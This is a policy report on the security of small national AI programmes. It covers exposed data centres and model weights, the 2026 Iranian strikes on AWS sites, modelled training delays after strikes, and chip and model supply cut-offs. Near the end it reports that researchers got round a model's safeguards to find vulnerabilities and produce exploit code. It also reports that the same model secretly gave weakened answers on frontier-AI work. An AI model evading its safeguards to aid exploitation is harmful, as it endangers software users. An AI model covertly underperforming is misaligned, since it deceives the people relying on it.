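# Strategic stability of small national AI programmes with exposed compute and model weights

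## What small national AI programmes are, and what strategic stability means

A small national AI programme is a state-backed effort, outside the United States and China, to train advanced AI with a small fraction of the leaders' computing power. South Korea, France, Canada, Switzerland, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all have some form of one in late 2026. Governments tend to describe these efforts as "sovereign AI". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, loosely defines the phrase as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests.

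Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, attributes growing interest in such programmes to rising tension between states and worry about relying on foreign suppliers. That worry grew in June 2026, when a US export-control order required the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its strongest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody until Washington lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Bego also expects a more divided and contested field to lower the barriers to physical and cyber attacks, but concedes that such forecasts are speculative.

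Three claims about the security of these programmes need to be assessed separately, since each could be true without the others. The first is that the programmes give rivals a reason to attack before they mature. The second is that they invite theft of the trained model or strikes on the data centres, because a small state protects both less well than the leading companies do. The third is that the state can deter neither attack nor theft, which matters little if nobody wants to attempt them. Most published analysis of AI and strategic stability concerns the United States and China, so much of what can be concluded about smaller states is inferred from the rivalry between those two.

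### What exists in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run them. Builders usually state the size of a data centre in megawatts. The research group Epoch AI estimated the largest one in operation in September 2026, Colossus 2 in the United States, at 946 megawatts. Some announcements count only the power for computing equipment and others count power for the whole site, so comparisons with that figure are rough.

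South Korea has the best models of any country outside the two leaders. Its science ministry has run an elimination contest since 2025 to produce a national model, and in August 2026 it narrowed the contest to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The state supplies each team with about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training). Renting them for all three teams costs about 120 billion won (some $90 million) for six months, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). The contest originally aimed for about 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models. Officials have since acknowledged that AI has advanced a long way (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

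Their answer is a second, much larger project, due to start in 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, gives its budget as 4.7 trillion won of public equity, of which 3.9 trillion would provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs. Companies that join must match the state's money. The stated goal is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, which is a lower target than the American frontier.

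Korean news reports include far bigger numbers, which need careful interpretation. A 2.4-gigawatt campus on the east coast broke ground in November, but a private company, GS Group, is building it, and the first phase should open in 2029, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race* (2026). The state's new supercomputer, Hangang, already exists, with 8,496 GPUs and a cost of 382.5 billion won, but AI training will share the machine with weather forecasts and car crash simulations, according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils $276 mil. 'Hangang' supercomputer* (2026).

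The UAE is building on a much larger scale. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 1-gigawatt data centre near Abu Dhabi inside a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Once complete, that first gigawatt would be larger than Colossus 2 is now. So far the UAE has a first block of 200 megawatts, which is due to come online this year and, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*, is almost finished. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

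The national AI company G42 is building the cluster, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive presents AI services as a possible export business. The UAE therefore fits the definition of a small national programme awkwardly, because it is more a host for very large amounts of compute, much of it in partnership with American firms, than a country struggling to train its own model.

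It is also the only case on this list in which data centres have already been attacked. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the government has since begun to replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites. The strikes show that states will attack data centres. They are weaker evidence that a rival would start a conflict to stop an AI programme, because the Amazon buildings were commercial facilities in a country caught up in a regional war.

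France's nearest equivalent is Mistral, a private company with indirect state backing. President Macron instructed French public offices to use Mistral in place of American tools, and the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts is among the customers paying in advance for computing capacity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*. Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs, according to Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*. It runs a 40-megawatt data hall near Paris. It plans 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030, according to Dagens PS's *Rekord*. The company is investing €4 billion in European data centres and promises firms and public agencies control over where their AI runs. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, admitted this summer that Mistral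 does not yet have the best language models, according to CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard*.

Canada is mostly buying access. BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) reports that the country has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity across all owners, and that the November 2026 budget promised to help Canadian companies reach another 500 through loan backstops and purchase guarantees. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) also reports an equity stake of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto model developer. A public supercomputer with a budget of C$890 million still has no operator, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale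 AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) describes the aim as providing computing power for the country's researchers, innovators and institutions.

Switzerland spends the least. Its Apertus project has 20 million francs of federal money to last until 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Как искусственный интеллект изменит Швейцарию в 2026 году*. Version 2.0 is training on thousands of GPUs at the Alps supercomputer in Lugano, and the project's co-leader Imanol Schlag says it will be the largest model the project can train on its own infrastructure. Schlag says in Blick's *Apertus 2.0* that the project is building it because nobody guarantees the Swiss access to foreign AI. People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but weaknesses on key tasks still limit it, Ibrahim (2026) found in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*.

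None of these programmes is near the frontier. The clearest measure is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmark tests into one score. For the Korean news agency Newspim, 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, set the Korean entries beside the leaders. In January 2026 the best model in the world scored 51 and the best Korean one 32. By August the figures were 63 and 47. The gap had narrowed from 19 points to 16, yet the best Korean model still scored less than the world's best had scored seven months earlier. All four Korean entries beat the main European and Canadian models. (The strongest of the four, Motif 3, came from the team that the ministry had just eliminated.)

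Five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings, and South Korea's public stake in its frontier project is about 0.5 per cent of that. Brookings concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole range of chips, data centres and models.

### Why compute and weights are different targets

An attacker can go after a programme's compute or after its model weights, and the consequences have little in common.

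Compute stays where its owner builds it and is hard to hide. The Abu Dhabi campus covers about 26 square kilometres, and the South Korean president attended the groundbreaking of GS Group's site in front of reporters. Compute is also slow to replace. GS Group expects about three years between breaking ground and the first phase of operation. Ali Asaria of the software company Transformer Lab told BetaKit in November that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price," so a state that lost a data centre could not easily rent another.

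Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. According to Chatham House, they determine how the model behaves. Together they make up the trained model, and they are stored as a file. For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, the file would be two terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. A connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer it in under half an hour.

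A missile strike that destroys a data centre does not give the attacker the model. If the owner keeps a copy elsewhere, the model survives, but the state loses the ability to run it for many users and to train its successor. The surviving copy is unusable until somebody loads it onto other chips. Theft cannot halt a programme, because the owner still has the model and has lost only exclusive possession. The owner may never learn that it was copied. An intruder who can alter the file might also corrupt it without being noticed, in which case a clean backup again limits the harm.

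The theft claim matters only for weights that a state has not released. Anyone may download Apertus, and the best Korean model is also open-weight, ranking sixth in the world among such models. Keeping weights secret does not fully protect a model, because an outsider who can query it can train another model on its answers to copy some of its abilities, a technique called distillation. The usual security scale for weights that a state wants to keep secret comes from the American research institute RAND. It runs from security level 1 (SL1), which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states.

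Dependence gives a rival or a supplier another way to interfere with a programme. A chokepoint is a product that others need and few can supply, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them. Every programme described here runs wholly or mainly on chips from one American company, Nvidia. In Japan, for example, Noetra, a venture developing AI for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs.

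### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival gains by attacking first or by racing to arm. The idea comes from American nuclear strategists of the late 1950s, who disputed the common belief that neither superpower would dare start a war once both had atomic weapons.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued against that belief in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), which appeared as a journal article in January 1959. He held that owning the bomb did not automatically produce deterrence, which was "delicate" and took continuing effort to maintain, in the summary by The Defense Post (2024). A state retaliates after the enemy's first strike, so it can use only the weapons that survive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's article, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, drew the same lesson for the bomber force, that plans should rest on the bombers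 that would remain after an attack rather than on the current inventory. A hundred bombers on a few known airfields may be useless by the time the order to retaliate arrives, and they give the enemy something to gain by striking first. Such a force lacks second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling added the effect of each side's fear on the other. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked whether a small initial chance of war could grow through a kind of multiplier as each side came to fear the other's fear. An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a state suffers 2 units of harm if it strikes first and 10 if it is struck first. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, its expected harm from waiting is 10*p*, so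 attacking becomes the better choice once *p* passes 20 per cent. If the state shelters its forces, so that it suffers only 4 units when struck first, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Now suppose both sides make this calculation, and each knows the other is making it. If their forces are vulnerable, a modest suspicion can bring one side close to its threshold, which gives the other a reason to raise its own estimate of *p*, even if neither wants a war.

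Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, applied the same reasoning to disarmament. He pointed out that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual answer on how many missiles a treaty should allow, because deterrence depends on how many are left after the enemy has fired. Suppose a state needs ten surviving missiles to deter, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one target. Against a force of 20, an attacker needs 20 missiles to cut the expected survivors to ten. Against a force of 200, it needs about 880, or 44 times as many for a force ten times as large. Very small forces can therefore be less stable than large ones. An AI programme with two data centres may have the same weakness, since an attacker has only two targets to destroy.

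Vulnerability carries over to AI fairly well, since data centres are fixed and few, but reciprocal fear carries over less well. A bomber on a runway can destroy the enemy's bombers at short notice, and its owner may feel pressed to use it before losing it. A data centre training a language model poses no such immediate threat, unless the state has tied its AI to weapons or to cyberattacks that are ready to launch.

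An early attack can be pre-emptive or preventive. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to attack. It attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no assault is imminent. Pre-emption happens in a crisis of hours or days and depends on intelligence about what the enemy is doing now. Prevention depends on a forecast, perhaps of several years, and the attacker can always wait to see whether the forecast comes true. An early attack on a small AI programme would usually be preventive.

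Deterrence also comes in two forms. Deterrence by punishment is the threat of retaliation, such as bombing an attacker's refinery if it bombs a data centre. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance through air defences or a second site that can take over the work. A state too weak to punish an attacker may still be able to use denial, and it may also have extended deterrence, a stronger state's promise to defend or avenge an ally. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known application of these ideas to AI, states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

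### A country to test the claims on

This report tests the claims on an invented case, the two-site country, because real programmes differ in too many ways for a clean test. The country has a main data centre of 120 megawatts with about 65,000 chips and a second of 40 megawatts with about 22,000. Together the two sites cost roughly $8 to 9 billion. The country has no nuclear weapons, one hostile neighbour and a great-power ally, and its best model is a year behind the frontier.

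The figures for chips and dollars per megawatt come from a plan for a coalition of states to build AI jointly, and they look reasonable compared with real projects. The two-site country pays between $50 million and $56 million per megawatt. Mistral's planned site at Borlänge in Sweden, at €1.2 billion for 23 megawatts, works out to about $61 million per megawatt, and GS Group's much larger campus to about $37 million. Cost per chip is less certain. South Korea's budget for Rubin GPUs works out to about $290,000 each, nearly three times the figure for the two-site country, although the budget may cover more than the chips, and newer chips do more work.

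| Programme or site | Power (megawatts) | Share of the largest operating data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Two-site country, main site | 120 | 13% |
| Two-site country, both sites | 160 | 17% |
| UAE, first block of Stargate | 200 | 21% |
| France, Mistral's hall near Paris | 40 | 4% |
| South Korea, contest GPUs and Hangang | about 21 (estimate) | 2% |
| Japan, Noetra's planned cluster | about 51 (estimate) | 5% |

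Both estimates use the two-site country's ratio of about 1.85 kilowatts per chip for chips of several types, so they give only the order of magnitude. The invented country is better equipped than most real ones. Its 87,000 chips are more than three times what Noetra plans and nearly nine times what South Korea's frontier project would buy. If the first claim fails for a programme of this size, it is unlikely to hold for a smaller one in the same position. The layout also matters because three-quarters of the compute is at one site.

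South Korea best fits the political half of the description. It has a hostile neighbour, an alliance with the United States and no nuclear weapons, although North Korea has them. The other countries differ from the description in ways that change the answer. France can threaten nuclear retaliation, so the claim that a small state has no deterrent does not apply there as stated. Switzerland is neutral and has no allies. The UAE has more compute than the two-site country, and a neighbour across the Gulf has already struck data centres in the UAE.

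## How much a strike on data centres would destroy, and for how long

The best evidence of what an attack does to a large data centre comes from the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026. Both sides hit data centres, and Amazon, which owned several of them, has publicly described the repairs to its customers. How much time an AI programme would lose depends on what share of its chips survives and how soon the state can replace the rest. A small state is worse placed than the United States or China on both counts.

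### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that drones struck two sites in the UAE directly and that a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale, or very large, cloud provider.

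AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are physically separate and have their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others should keep the region running. The UAE region lost two of its three zones. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem reported disruption. Spare zones protect customers against a fire or power failure at one site, but much less against an attack on several sites at once. A country with two data centres is similarly vulnerable to an attack on both.

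The damage went beyond the explosions. AWS described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In April a second zone failed in Bahrain, which took that whole region offline. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes another Iranian missile attack on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 21 July. (CNN dates the initial attack there to 30 April, so it may mean a different building from the one damaged in March.)

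The sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). On 15 September, six and a half months after the first attack, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Repairs continued on the other two UAE zones, one of which had survived the attack of 1 March, according to Help Net Security. AWS said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

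Amazon may have delayed rebuilding because it was reluctant to install new equipment where more missiles could land. Lack of money does not explain the delay. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026. That is about 25 times the cost of everything the two-site country owns. Six months is therefore more useful as a guide to delays while the enemy can still attack, and a poor measure of how fast a rich owner can rebuild in peacetime.

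Most AWS customers had moved to other regions, restoring from backups where they had them, before AWS declared the losses permanent. A bank can do this because its software runs on ordinary servers that AWS also has in other countries. An AI programme that needs tens of thousands of scarce chips in one place would find it much harder to move.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. After the July attack, Iran again cited the cloud services that Amazon provides to US military intelligence. Amazon does hold part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but it is less clear that the damaged buildings held anything important to the war. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, said that classified government work stays in US-only facilities, though the attacks might have affected contractors' data. Responsible Statecraft's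 *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) takes Iran's reasoning more seriously. It argues that the same cloud served Gulf banks and American targeting, and notes that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets.

Economic harm was probably part of the purpose too. Iran was attacking refineries, oil exports and tourist sites, and the Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. G42, the company building the Abu Dhabi campus, was one of only two non-American firms they named.

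The United States and Israel also attacked data centres in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which draws on Bloomberg. CNN counted at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked by August. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had targeted the Ukrainian government's data centre in an early cruise missile attack. The government kept working because it quickly moved its systems to cloud servers elsewhere in Europe.

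These attacks took place in wars that had already begun. The attackers targeted cloud services and government computers that they considered useful to the enemy at the time, and none of the attacks was meant to stop a frontier AI project.

The closest thing to an exception is Iran's April video threatening the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. The video included a map, and two people confirmed the location to Reuters. But the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already come under attack, so Iran had a military reason to threaten it that was unrelated to what the chips might train.

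The UAE's plan to split up the campus has not stopped construction. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the first phase will continue with some added protection. An executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that work on the site had never stopped. Reuters could not establish how much money or time the changes would add, but some increase is likely because, as The National points out, chips that train a model together work best when they are close to each other. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

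### How far strikes would set back the leaders

Amazon's experience shows how long a building can stay out of use, but a national AI effort would not necessarily be delayed by the same amount. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much attacks on compute would delay the United States and China in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

The calculation starts with a target for effective compute, the amount of chips and software combined that is needed to train a system of a given ability. An algorithm that gets the same result from half as many calculations doubles the effective compute of every chip a country owns. The modeller then combines a forecast of each country's chips, and of how they are spread among data centres, with a forecast of software progress. More compute speeds up software progress, because researchers need chips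 for their experiments. China now has about 14 per cent of world compute, and the model lowers this to 9 per cent by the time of the strike, assuming that the routes by which China gets foreign chips will partly close.

A simulated strike removes some of the country's chips, and the delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach the target. The simulation has three levels of attack.

| Level of attack | What the country loses | Effect on progress |
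|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50 to 90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | Most new chips for years | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Existing compute and chip supply together | Peak delay not much longer, but late attacks still have an effect |
| Maximal | 90% of existing compute, then 90% of new compute every month | The largest effect |

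The top row shows that a country could lose nine-tenths of its chips and barely fall behind, because both leaders are adding chips so quickly that most of their compute has always yet to be delivered. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country has 100 units of compute, its stock doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 units. The planned deliveries still arrive, so after one year the country has 110 units instead of 200 and is about ten months behind its old path. After two years it has 310 units instead of 400 and is a little over four months behind. After three years the gap is about two months.

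An attack on the supply of chips does more than a strike on data centres because it stops the country from replacing destroyed chips. But it works best early, while most of the chips are still unbuilt. By the time a country has powerful models to show, it has already installed much of the compute it needs. An attacker would therefore have to act when the evidence of danger was weakest.

A government can also recover by concentrating its surviving compute in one company. In the model, it gives the leading company nine-tenths of the surviving compute and of everything built later, and the company stops serving customers and puts all of it into AI research. If that company held 20 of the country's 100 units and an attack destroyed 75, it would get 22.5 of the remaining 25, which is more than it had before the attack. In the simulation, concentration cancels nearly all of the delay from a medium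 attack and can speed the leading company up after a light one.

Across the scenarios, the modeller's overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. No simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. Even these delays would require attacks on several dozen targets in a country with nuclear weapons.

These numbers are rough because they depend on forecasts of chip production and software progress, both of which could be badly wrong. The modeller also assumes that the victim keeps building on its original schedule whatever the cost, but concedes that private investors would be slow to pay for new data centres after an attack on the old ones. If funding ran out, the delay would be longer. The calculation covers only compute, so it excludes other effects, such as the loss of researchers.

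### Which of these offsets a small state lacks

The model does not cover smaller states, so applying it to them is an inference. Most of the reasons a strike achieves so little against the United States or China do not apply to a country with two data centres.

Small programmes differ from leaders most in their flow of new chips. Much of a leader's recovery comes from equipment it already planned to install. A small programme usually buys in large, infrequent orders. South Korea's frontier project, for instance, has a budget for one block of 10,000 GPUs. After a strike, such a programme's stock doesn't grow until the government finds more money, orders more chips and receives them. In the example above, the country with 10 surviving units had 110 a year later, but it would still have had 10 if it had finished buying before the strike.

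Replacing destroyed chips also depends on foreign companies and governments. Gupta (2026) notes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that geopolitics as well as commerce determined which countries got priority for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in late 2025. A government that controls chip exports could block a replacement order altogether.

At $50 million to $56 million per megawatt, replacing the two-site country's main site would cost $6 billion to $6.7 billion, nearly twice the public budget of South Korea's frontier project. Insurance may not cover much of this. A specialist at the insurance broker Marsh, quoted by CNN, says some insurers no longer want to insure certain data centre risks. A government that had to persuade its parliament to pay for the first data centre would have to do so again, this time against the objection that the first had been a target.

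A small state also has less compute to redirect to its national programme after a strike. The leading American company has only part of its country's compute, so the US government could give it much more. In the two-site country, the national programme already has nearly all the compute. Real countries have other data centres, but many belong to foreign companies. Gupta reports that 90 per cent of India's AI compute runs on American servers. The Indian government could try to seize those machines in an emergency, but this would cause a dispute with the United States, whose chips India would need to rebuild.

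The state would still have some ways to recover. An attack on buildings does not remove what its researchers have learned, and the state can cheaply keep copies of its code, training data and weights in another country. It can use new methods that others publish. It can also close its public AI service for a time and use the service's chips for training. It could rent compute from an ally with some to spare, but this would create the dependence on foreign suppliers that many of these programmes exist to avoid.

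### The delay for the two-site country

A short calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the two-site country is training a model when an attack destroys one of its data centres. Let *W* be the months of training left at full capacity, *s* the share of compute that survives, and *T* the months until the country has replaced what it lost.

Before replacement, the surviving chips do *s* months' worth of the planned training in each month. By the end of *T* months they have done *sT*. If that is less than *W*, the run is still unfinished when the new chips arrive, and *W* − *sT* months of work remain at full speed. The run ends after *T* + *W* − *sT* months instead of *W*, so the delay is:

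*T*(1 − *s*), if *sT* is less than *W*

If *sT* is at least *W*, the surviving site finishes the run by itself before the replacement arrives. It takes *W*/*s* months, and the delay is:

*W*(1/*s* − 1), if *sT* is at least *W*

Suppose the attack destroys the 120-megawatt site. The remaining 40 megawatts are a quarter of the total, so *s* is 0.25. If six months of training were left and replacement takes twelve months, the surviving site completes three months' worth of work in that time. The rest takes another three months once the new chips are running. The model is ready after fifteen months instead of six, a delay of nine months.

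The delay changes with the time to replacement and with what the attack destroyed:

| Months until replacement (*T*) | Smaller site lost | Main site lost | Both sites lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 months | 2.25 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 2 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 24 | 2 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 36 | 2 months | 18 months | 36 months |

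Losing the smaller site would delay the run by at most two months, because the main site could finish it alone. If the main site were destroyed instead, the smaller site could complete the model in 24 months, so the delay could not exceed 18 months. That limit applies only to the model already in training. If replacing the main site took 36 months, the programme would lose the equivalent of 27 months of computing at full capacity, which would delay later models.

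If a strike destroys both sites, *s* is zero, no training happens until replacement, and the delay is *T*. With a twelve-month replacement, the delay is only three months longer than after losing the main site alone, but with a 36-month replacement it is twice as long. The country also has nowhere to run the models it has already finished, whereas with one site left it could still offer a reduced service.

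These figures assume that a recent checkpoint survives somewhere. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which training can resume. It is several times the size of the finished weights, but still small enough to store cheaply abroad. Without one, the country has to repeat the training it had done. If the run was half finished after six months, losing both sites and every checkpoint would delay the programme by 18 months at *T* = 12, including six months to repeat the lost training. The lack of a backup elsewhere also hurt Amazon's customers in Bahrain who kept their data only in that region.

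Twelve months looks optimistic for replacing a data centre that has to be rebuilt from bare ground. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the groundbreaking of a data centre project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The project has rich backers and American partners, and its first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026, about 19 months later. GS Group in South Korea expects its first phase to take about three years. If the building and its power connection survive, replacement could be much faster, because the country would need only chips and repairs. Further attacks could prolong it, as they may have done in Bahrain.

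Replacement capacity may also arrive in stages, which the formula leaves out. If half of the lost capacity came back after six months and the rest after twelve, the delay from losing the main site would fall from 9 months to 6.75.

The delay also depends on how the country divides work between its sites. The calculation treats them as one pool, but training across distant sites is inefficient, and a country might well train only at the main site and use the smaller one to serve the public. After losing the main site, it could close the public service and move training to the remaining 40 megawatts. That is a third of the 120 megawatts it had used for training, so *s* rises to 0.33 and the delay at *T* = 12 falls by one month, to eight months. A leading American company could shift its remaining compute to training in the same way, which would reduce its delay much more.

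The timing of an attack has a larger effect. If the main site is destroyed, the delay to the current model cannot exceed three times *W*. If one month of training remained, the smaller site would take four months to finish it, and the model would be three months late. A strike after training ends cannot delay the model, provided that a copy of the weights survives.

### Nine months at the pace of the frontier

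A nine-month delay matters more for AI than for a power station or a railway, because AI advances faster. The evaluation group METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

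At that pace, the frontier's time horizon doubles 2.5 times during a nine-month delay, growing nearly sixfold. The two-site country was already a year behind, which corresponds to a tenfold gap. After the attack it is 21 months behind, and the gap is more than fiftyfold. During an 18-month delay, the frontier's time horizon would double five times, growing by a factor of 32.

These factors probably exaggerate the practical loss. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that forecasts based on them overstate what AI can do in real research work. Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of real task that its models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If time horizons on real work doubled every 7.2 months,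 half as fast as METR's estimate, nine months would mean a factor of about 2.4 rather than six, which is still a substantial loss. A time horizon also measures only what a model can do on certain tasks, and it does not translate directly into military or economic power.

Fast progress elsewhere can also shorten the delay. Over nine months, other developers may publish an open-weight model better than the one the country was training. The country could then abandon its own run and adapt the newer model on its remaining 40 megawatts, since adapting a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. A state that mainly wants useful AI in its ministries and companies might lose a great deal of money but only a few months to a strike on the main site. The loss would be greater for a state that built the programme to avoid relying on foreign models, because it would have to rely on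 one until it could rebuild.

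## Stopping a programme without force by withholding chips and models

A state that supplies a small AI programme can slow it without attacking it. Small programmes buy their chips abroad, some rent computing power from foreign companies, and their researchers increasingly rely on foreign AI models to write code. The United States controls most of this supply, and in 2026 it twice restricted parts of it at short notice. Those measures show how quickly it can act, but neither was aimed at a small national programme, so it remains unclear whether the United States would act against a friendly state's AI.

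### What a supplier can withhold

Chips are the largest dependency. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chip exports need a licence. Leicht (2026) thinks Washington could cut off chips very easily, because it has the legal powers, American buyers would take the unsold chips, and the supply runs through one American firm, Nvidia. He makes this argument in *The Moonshot*, an essay on what it would take for a group of middle powers to build frontier AI. Changing manufacturer may not help. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), American export rules also cover some advanced chips made abroad, even after a foreign company has built them into a server.

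A chip embargo would be slow to affect a programme that already has its machines. In South Korea, an embargo would threaten the government's planned purchase of 10,000 GPUs for its frontier project, but the Hangang supercomputer would keep running. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that when the US Commerce Department tightened its policy on Chinese-owned firms abroad around the end of May 2026, it did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had, or require servicing to end.

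A programme can lose rented computing power sooner, because someone else owns the machines. A state can face a similar risk even when the data centre is on its own soil. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data centre and its cloud service, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. A programme that accepted those terms would depend on an American operator to keep its chips running.

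AI models are the quickest to withdraw, since the supplier runs them on its own computers and only has to cut off access. The models that matter most to a research programme are coding agents, which write, run and test software with little supervision. Leicht expects agents to outnumber people at leading AI companies in 2027. He budgets $3 billion for foreign agents over the first 18 months of a four-year, $500 billion project. That is 0.6 per cent of the total, yet he expects work to go much more slowly without them until the project has good agents of its own.

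A company can also refuse this help without a government order. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, and users got no warning. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but kept them. A national AI laboratory would run into them far more often than the average customer, because building such systems is its main work.

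### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defence against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned that Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

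The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

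During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also tested older and weaker models and found that many of them could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the US government withdrew a product worldwide because of an ability that was already widely available.

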